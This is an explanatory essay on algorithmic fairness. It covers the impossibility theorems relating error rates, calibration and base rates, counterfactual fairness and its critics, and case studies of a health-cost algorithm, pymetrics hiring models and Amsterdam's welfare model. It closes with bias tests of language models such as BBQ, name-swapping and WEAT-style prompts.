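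### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that the difference in error rates was a consequence of equal predictive value. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of the *pN* people who reoffend, the algorithm flags a fraction 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. Of the (1 − p)N who do not, it flags a fraction FPR, the false positive rate. The numbers of true and false positives are therefore

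TP = (1 − FNR) × pN and FP = FPR × (1 − p)N.

The positive predictive value, PPV, is TP/(TP + FP), so FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the two expressions and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This holds for any group and any method of prediction. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a PPV of 1, where there are no false positives.

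Suppose an algorithm has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 600 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 300 people reoffend and the algorithm flags 210 of them. Because 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 350 people in all, including 140 of the 300 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, 180 people reoffend and the algorithm flags 126 of them. It flags 210 people in all, including 84 of the 420 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 20%.

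The designers could equalise the false positive rates, but another measure would have to change. If they lowered the first group's rate to 20% and kept both predictive values at 60%, the algorithm would miss 70% of the reoffenders in that group. If they instead kept both false negative rates at 30%, the predictive value in the first group would rise to 78%, so flagged people in that group would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the second.

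In the COMPAS data, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. This difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants offset only part of this effect. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable but did not determine its exact size.

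*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probability scores, without requiring a cut-off. Unless a score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, it cannot meet all three of these conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group (in the stricter sense), reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

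A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give x = 1 − y and 0.7x = 0.3(1 − y). Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1.

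When base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold, but the simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The result applies equally to risk estimates made by people.

Philosophers have since tested whether weakening calibration removes the conflict. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) finds that the conflict remains under a weaker condition, which requires only that differences between groups' average scores match differences in their base rates. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

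The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given. The COMPAS figures are based on arrests, and Edenberg and Wood point out that black men are more likely to live in neighbourhoods with many police, and so more likely to face rearrest. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but police catch 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded base rates would be 36% and 24%. An algorithm that predicted arrests perfectly would be calibrated and have equal error rates, yet it would flag the first group 1.5 times as often as the second, even though both reoffend at the same rate.

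### Counterfactual fairness

Group criteria compare different people with one another. A causal definition instead compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. For someone in group *a* with other features *x*, this requires

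P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction *y* and every other group *a′*. Here Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction that results from setting the person's group to *a′*. Anything that group membership causes changes with it, while background factors stay as they were.

Their example is an insurer who charges more for red cars, because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one race also like red cars more, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. To put numbers on this, let a driver's liking for red be X = U + A, where *U* is aggressiveness and *A* is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. Consider a driver with X = 3 and A = 1. The calculation has three steps:

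1. Infer the background factor from what is known: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set *A* to 0.
3. Recompute what follows: X = 2 + 0 = 2.

An insurer who sets prices by *X* would have charged this driver less if the driver had been of another race. The pricing is therefore unfair by this definition, even though the insurer never looks at race. An insurer who uses race to work out *U* would charge the same in both cases. Ignoring race can therefore create a bias that using race could remove.

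Kusner and colleagues suggest that their definition also makes the conflict between group criteria irrelevant. They argue that if group membership affects the outcome, developers should predict only the part of the outcome that membership does not cause. In their causal model, that part is independent of group, so the base rates no longer differ. But if prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their income and default on loans, a bank would have to disregard that extra risk even though it is real. The bank would also need a correct causal model, and data alone rarely establish which model is correct.

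A 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley shows how much a judgment of bias depends on the causal model. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but this gap disappeared within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagram, sex can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. There was little sign of a direct effect. Whether the indirect effect counts as bias is a moral question, and some versions of counterfactual fairness let the analyst exclude causal routes considered acceptable.

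*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that the diagram itself is a mistake. Separating the two routes requires modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism could change while the others stayed the same. This treats sex as a trait that a person has independently of society and that then causes things such as a choice of subject. The paper argues that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Military rank is a simpler case. Someone whom nobody obeys or salutes is not a general, whatever badge they wear, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if only their rank changed. If sex and race are similar, there is no clear answer to what would happen if either changed alone.

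*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who applies the definition must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. For example, the male counterpart of a female applicant could have the same CV, or the CV she would have had after growing up as a boy.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models on the grounds that they make the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit. This helps because critics can then dispute a particular arrow in a causal diagram, but it does not answer the objection to having a separate node for sex at all.

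The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a more direct reply by Naftali Weinberger, who proposes studying signals of race and sex rather than race and sex themselves. Nobody can change only an applicant's race, but an auditor can easily change the name on an application, and paired-prompt tests of language models do much the same. This approach can test whether a decision-maker reacts to a signal, but it does not cover everything people mean by racial disadvantage, because an applicant's education and work history may already reflect it.

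*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) drops the modularity assumption by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. These keep the causal laws fixed and trace a difference back to different starting conditions, instead of changing one variable directly. This avoids the technical objection, but someone still has to decide which alternative starting conditions are relevant.

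### What the conflict means for fairness

Many researchers conclude that the right criterion depends on what the prediction is used for. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a higher-risk score leads to a longer sentence. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the expected difference in sentence between black and white defendants is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months, that is 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months. If a higher-risk score led to help with housing or employment instead, a false positive would be a benefit, and black defendants would have less reason to object to their higher false positive rate.

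Even where false positives do harm, their rate can be a poor guide to how an algorithm treats people. In the worked example, the first group had 140 false positives among 300 non-reoffenders. Suppose police arrest another 400 people from that group for trivial matters, none of them reoffends, and the algorithm correctly gives them all low scores. The false positive rate drops from 47% to 20%, the same as in the second group, but the 140 people are no better off. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm errors do to each group. Where a mistake harms one group more, this can justify using a different cut-off.

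The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that is a condition of fairness. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each person holding a coin with a known chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts heads for any coin whose chance is above 50%. In a simple version, room A has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. About half the tosses in each room land heads.

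The algorithm is expected to be wrong about one of the ten tosses that land tails in room A, a false positive rate of 10%, and four of the ten in room B, a rate of 40%. The predictive values also differ, at 90% and 60% respectively. But the algorithm uses the best possible information about every coin and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. If it treats nobody unfairly, then equal error rates and equal predictive value are not necessary for fairness. The algorithm is still calibrated, because a score of 0.6 always means a 60% chance. On this view, the impossibility theorems do not rule out fairness, because they show a conflict among criteria that a fair algorithm need not meet.

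In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The chance of heads is a fact about the individual coin, but COMPAS scores a defendant by how similar people behaved. This is a good reason not to apply the conclusion about coins directly to COMPAS, since two defendants with the same score may differ in ways the questionnaire misses. The argument does not show which further criterion a fair algorithm has to satisfy.

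Other critics question Hedden's defence of calibration. Hu objects that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs. A score may correspond to the same risk for black and white defendants overall, but to different risks for young black men and older white women. Calibration also permits obvious unfairness. A lender could assess white applicants individually but give every black applicant the average risk for black applicants. The scores would be calibrated, but reliable black applicants would lose loans because the lender ignored their records. Hedden can accept this example, having claimed only that calibration is necessary for fairness.

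In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the whole debate is about the wrong thing. Even if COMPAS had made equal errors for both races, people could still question whether the state should jail people for crimes they have not committed. In hiring, vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. One such tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video. The tool could select men and women at equal rates and still be a poor way to choose employees.

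An algorithm's effect also depends on the people who use it. Narayanan cites research which found that after Kentucky introduced risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, so white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Researchers could not have found this from statistics about the scores alone. Narayanan therefore wants them to study the whole decision-making system, including appeals, staff and the goals people chose for it.

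The claim that algorithmic fairness is a category error goes further than these examples justify. Narayanan accepts that error rates can be useful diagnostics, since they may reveal discrimination in the wider system, but objects to treating them as constraints to satisfy. A gap in error rates is then a reason to investigate, while finding no gap is weak evidence that the system doesn't discriminate.

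### Which definitions apply to language models

Most group criteria need a known population, a prediction for each person and a record of what happened. A company that uses a language model to sort job applications has the first two, and can later record the performance of the people it hires. The criteria then apply much as they do to COMPAS. They are harder to apply to a chatbot that drafts emails and explains medical results. As *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the usual group measures rely on class labels, such as "approved" and "rejected", which open-ended text does not have.

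*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) argues that each of the main fairness frameworks either does not extend to general-purpose language models or is unworkable in practice. The simplest framework, fairness through unawareness, means leaving protected attributes out of the data. A lender can delete a "gender" column, but such information appears throughout ordinary text, and language models can often guess a writer's age, sex and location. Removing it can also damage the meaning. If a story says that Alice found a South American trip easy because of a childhood in Portugal, replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the clue that Alice went to Brazil.

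Demographic parity has been adapted for language models in different forms. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines "equal social group associations" as a neutral word being equally likely whichever group the text mentions, and "replicated distributions" as a word being as likely in the model's output as in some reference dataset. These definitions can conflict. If "engineer" appears twice as often with men as with women in the reference text, equal associations require the model to remove the difference, while replicated distributions require it to keep the difference. Anthis and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about image searches for "CEO", where the target could be equal numbers of men and women or the proportions among actual chief executives.

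A newer adaptation concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines group fairness as roughly equal average rewards across social groups:

|E[reward | group i] − E[reward | group j]| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap that one is willing to accept. This is easy to compute because a reward is a single number. But a gap shows unfair scoring only if the texts from the two groups were equally good, much as unequal selection rates are hard to interpret when qualifications differ.

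Counterfactual fairness carries over to language models only in a weak form. Testers can easily change a name or dialect in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. Anthis and colleagues object that realistic counterfactuals would differ in more than the features visible in the text, and that no single causal model could cover all the uses of a general-purpose system. Changing a name therefore tests only whether the model reacts to the name, which is useful to know, but Kusner and colleagues' definition requires much more.

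Fair representations, which requires a model's internal representations to contain no information about protected attributes, works less well. Gender may be irrelevant to a loan decision but essential to a medical question, so removing it throughout the model would improve the loan decision but make the medical answer worse. Two models that are each fair by some criterion also may not form a fair system when one uses the other's output.

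Despite its title, *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* does not contain a theorem like that of Kleinberg and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might avoid the problems, and that researchers still need to measure how far a model can satisfy the existing ones. They recommend evaluating models in particular contexts, using data from developers about how people use them.

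## Evidence from systems in use

Companies and governments rarely release the records of decisions and outcomes needed to apply most fairness criteria. Researchers who have obtained such records have measured disparities among real patients, job applicants and welfare claimants, and in one case traced the disparity to a single design choice.

### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that coordinate care for patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients to study a widely used algorithm. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified the top 3% for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider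 anyone above the 55th percentile. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past medical costs, but not race.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and laboratory results at any given score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this affected access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

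The bias came from the choice of what to predict. The health systems wanted to know who needed care, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Its scores were close to calibrated across races for cost. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. As predictions of illness, however, the scores were far from calibrated across races.

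Ranking patients by cost gave different results from ranking them by illness because care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of care next year and the other $8,200. Even a perfect prediction of cost ranks the second person lower. Everyone in the data had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients. Their records do not show how much each contributed.

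The researchers then tested the explanation by training three new models on the same patients in the same way, again without race, and varying only the target.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
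| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists partly to save money. This case is unusually strong evidence because the researchers changed one design choice and saw the gap between groups change, whereas a gap found only in a set of records could have many causes.

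Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

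A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People have to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the count may miss illness in those who get less care. If so, the true gap was larger. Developers can still compare candidate targets before they build anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the choice between cost and illness using a method called AEquity, and found that records from 1,024 patients were enough to identify the less biased target.

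### A hiring vendor's recommendations

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million job applications that models from one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, so the study does not cover the screening tools that vendors now build with language models.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games instead of sending pymetrics a CV. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a human was unlikely to look at applicants the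 model did not recommend.

Bommasani and colleagues judged the recommendations by the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to decide whether a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny. The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. In the study's version, a position has "adverse impact" on a group if it meets two conditions:

- The impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is below 0.8.
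- The difference is statistically significant. If *s₁* and *s₂* are the two selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together, then z = (s₂ − s₁)/√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] must be at least 1.96.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio for black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes. An earlier analysis by pymetrics pooled its data this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

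But nobody applies for a job at "all positions together", and American guidelines assess each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the problem with an imaginary tool that favours black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants from each group for each job, it might look like this:

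| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Finance job | 42 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 112 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.93 |

The finance job fails the test, with a ratio below 0.8 and a z of about 2.5. With only 20 applicants per group, the same rates would give a z of about 1.1, which could easily be chance. The pooled figures pass comfortably because the extra recommendations for warehouse work offset most of the missing ones in finance, but black applicants are still less likely to be recommended for the finance job.

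Bommasani and colleagues tested each position that had enough data and found adverse impact on black applicants in 82 of 772 positions and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883. These figures are corrected for the number of tests, since some positions would otherwise fail by chance. The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants.

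These percentages are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's summary gives them as shares of applicants. They do not mean that the models wrongly rejected a quarter of black applicants, because the models recommended many of the people who applied to the affected positions. The study estimates that 11,513 more applications from black applicants (7.45% of that group's applications) and 29,320 more from Asian applicants (3.75%) would have succeeded if the models had recommended every group at the highest group's rate.

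Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so the pooled figures probably hid the problem mainly by mixing the affected positions with many where the gap was small or slightly reversed. Grouping the positions into broad occupations still hid it everywhere except in architecture and engineering, where the ratios were 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported theirs. They expect the true number of affected applications to be higher. That seems likely, but the true percentages could be higher or lower, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

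The study also found that the same people tended to fail repeatedly. If four positions each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% of people who applied to all four would get no recommendation. In fact, 10% got none. Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so applying again within that period didn't give them a new assessment. In data from an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what independent decisions would produce. However, Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, and some may have failed repeatedly because they suited none of the jobs.

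The vendor, pymetrics, tried to remove disparities from each model during development. An outside audit, described in the *pymetrics audit result whitepaper*, confirmed that its testing process produced models that met the four-fifths rule. One possible explanation for the different results is that later applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model. The company gave Bommasani and colleagues its data and had no power to veto their findings. Its present owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

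The cause of the disparities is still unknown. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains "no causal evidence". She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may play it more cautiously than someone who has always had enough money. Bana also points out that the models learned from each firm's current employees, who may not have been diverse. The researchers could not test either idea by retraining the models with something changed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did to test theirs.

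Adverse impact also does not establish that an employer broke the law. It can lead to an investigation into whether the screening served a real business need and whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met that need equally well. The data do not measure how well the games predict performance at work.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove a bias in advance

The city of Amsterdam looked for bias in a welfare model before using it, found some and corrected it. The model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out applications that deserved investigation. An investigator could then demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit them at home, so a mistaken flag could be distressing even if the applicant eventually received the money. The city released the code and ran tests on its data for journalists, who published the results in 2025. This account follows Lighthouse Reports'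 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Smart Check used 15 features, including information about housing, income and assets, but not gender or nationality. It was trained on past investigations, in which caseworkers had labelled applications as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

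The city had to choose a definition of fairness, and its first model shows how much depended on that choice.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
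| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. Amsterdam chose the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations should burden each group equally.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace.

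To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, which means making some examples count for more than others. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label "investigation-worthy". If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50. Weighting the other 60 Western applicants by 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants by 1.25 makes those totals equal too. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

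The correction worked on the 2021–22 applications, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But it also widened the gap in false discovery rates and a gap the city had not tried to correct, between full-time parents and everyone else.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. (The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry dates the pilot from April to July.) The bias was now reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project. The project's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still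 states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Lighthouse Reports found that there were too many flags probably because the cut-off score was too low for a population in which few applications were suspicious. The city could have raised it. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, partly because of how bias was measured. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not worth investigating. If the model wrongly flags 20% of such people in each of two groups, and they make up 50% of one group and 70% of the other, the false positive shares are 10% and 14%. A change in who applies can therefore create or reverse a gap even if the false positive rates stay the same.

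The investigators who checked the flags may also have affected the results, because a flag counts as mistaken when an investigator decides that the application did not merit one. Before Smart Check, caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. The pilot's errors had the same pattern, but the pilot lasted only a few months and may not have included enough people to rule out chance. European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists could work only with totals for each group. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

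### Questions that the records leave open

All three studies showed that real people in different groups fared differently, which no test on invented cases can show. The health study also identified the design choice responsible for the difference. A simpler test, which changes a patient's recorded race and checks whether the score changes, would have found no bias because race was not an input.

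It is much harder to tell from records what a system would have done if one thing about a person had been different. Black and white applicants to pymetrics differed in many aspects of their gameplay at once, and the data do not show which of these mattered. Bommasani and colleagues reran the models to see how a sample of 939 people would have fared with 495 different ones, and found that every person got a recommendation from at least 52. This changed the job but kept the applicant the same. To keep the job the same and change the applicant's race, the researchers would have had to know how that applicant would then have played the games, which again raises the problem with causal definitions of fairness.

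Employers also have no outcome data for the applicants they reject, so they can't tell whether a lower recommendation rate reflects the applicants' worse prospects or errors in the model. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This would require more interviews, but it would supply the missing data.

Finally, a table of decisions does not show how a model reached them. Two hiring models could recommend the same people, one by relying on caution in the balloon game and the other on processing speed, and they would need different repairs. Amsterdam had chosen a type of model designed to let people see how each feature affects the score. This was not enough to explain the pilot, because a mistaken flag also depends on an investigator's later judgement, which is not in the model.

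## Tests of what language models say and decide

An auditor can test a language model by changing only the name on an application and running the model again, which the pymetrics data did not allow. Such tests measure behavioural bias, usually against the standard that a name, dialect or accent should make no difference. They work even on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

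### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. One of the most widely used for social bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. In one item, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Another version includes the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to test whether the model follows the text.

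For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers that pick a person − 1).

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and picks the stereotyped person in eight of the other ten, its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" for 98% of ambiguous questions, so its score could be at most 0.02, even if every other answer was stereotyped. GPT-4 also wrote about different groups in a similar tone on a second benchmark and treated them almost alike in 70 yes/no decisions.

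Good results on BBQ show that a model avoids guessing when a question invites a stereotype. They are weaker evidence about tasks where the model has to choose, such as ranking job applicants.

### Changing a name

The paired-prompt method comes from field experiments in which researchers answer job advertisements with identical CVs under different names. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) applied this method to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They combined 120 real CVs with common male and female names, or with gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate prompts, they asked each model to rate the candidate from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them and propose a salary.

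Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, and they usually got higher ratings. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. A test of hiring alone would have missed the bias against women in pay.

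Gerszberg and colleagues also calculate a bias score, which is 1 minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no effect. For a given difference, the p-value shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so with about 180,000 queries per model, even a trivial difference can score close to 1. The percentages are a better guide to how much gender mattered.

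Other tests have found differences that go against familiar prejudices. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models tended to favour gay people. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave eight AI evaluators the same content in different languages. The evaluators that scored answers from 1 to 5 gave answers in Hindi and Hebrew about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than those in Italian, French and Spanish. Reward models, which supply scores for post-training, gave English the lowest scores after adjustment for each model's scale. All these results violate a symmetry standard, whichever group benefits.

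Two prompts meant to differ only in a person's race may also differ in how natural they sound. Writers often mention that a president is black but seldom that one is white, so "a white president" is an odd phrase, and a model may react to the oddness. Using names to indicate race avoids this problem, although a name can also suggest age, class or religion.

### Association tests

Psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test for people whose stated opinions may not match their behaviour. It measures how quickly someone sorts words when, for example, women's names share a key with family words rather than career words. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the idea to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words according to the company they keep in text. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, first scores how much closer a word *w*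 is to one set of words, *A*, than to another, *B*:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. If a name has an average similarity of 0.30 to career words and 0.20 to family words, its score is 0.10. The test then compares two sets of names, *X* and *Y*:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

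For male and female names with career and family words, Caliskan and colleagues found a *d* of 1.81, close to the maximum of 2.

WEAT measures representational bias and needs access to the vectors, which companies often keep private. Bai and colleagues therefore turned it into a prompt. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each. If N(a, A) is the number of words from set *A* that the model pairs with group *a*, N(b, A) the number from the same set that it pairs with group *b*, and so on, then

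bias = N(a, A)/[N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B)/[N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1.

The score is the share of group *a*'s words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for group *b*, minus 1. It is 0 when there is no association and 1 when every word fits. In one run, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

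Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes. The strongest associations involved race. GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words in one list with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The effect was smaller when the test used African and European names instead. The colour words may exaggerate the racial association, since "black" also has negative meanings unrelated to people, as in "a black mood".

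In a second test, GPT-4 had to make decisions. For example, it invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

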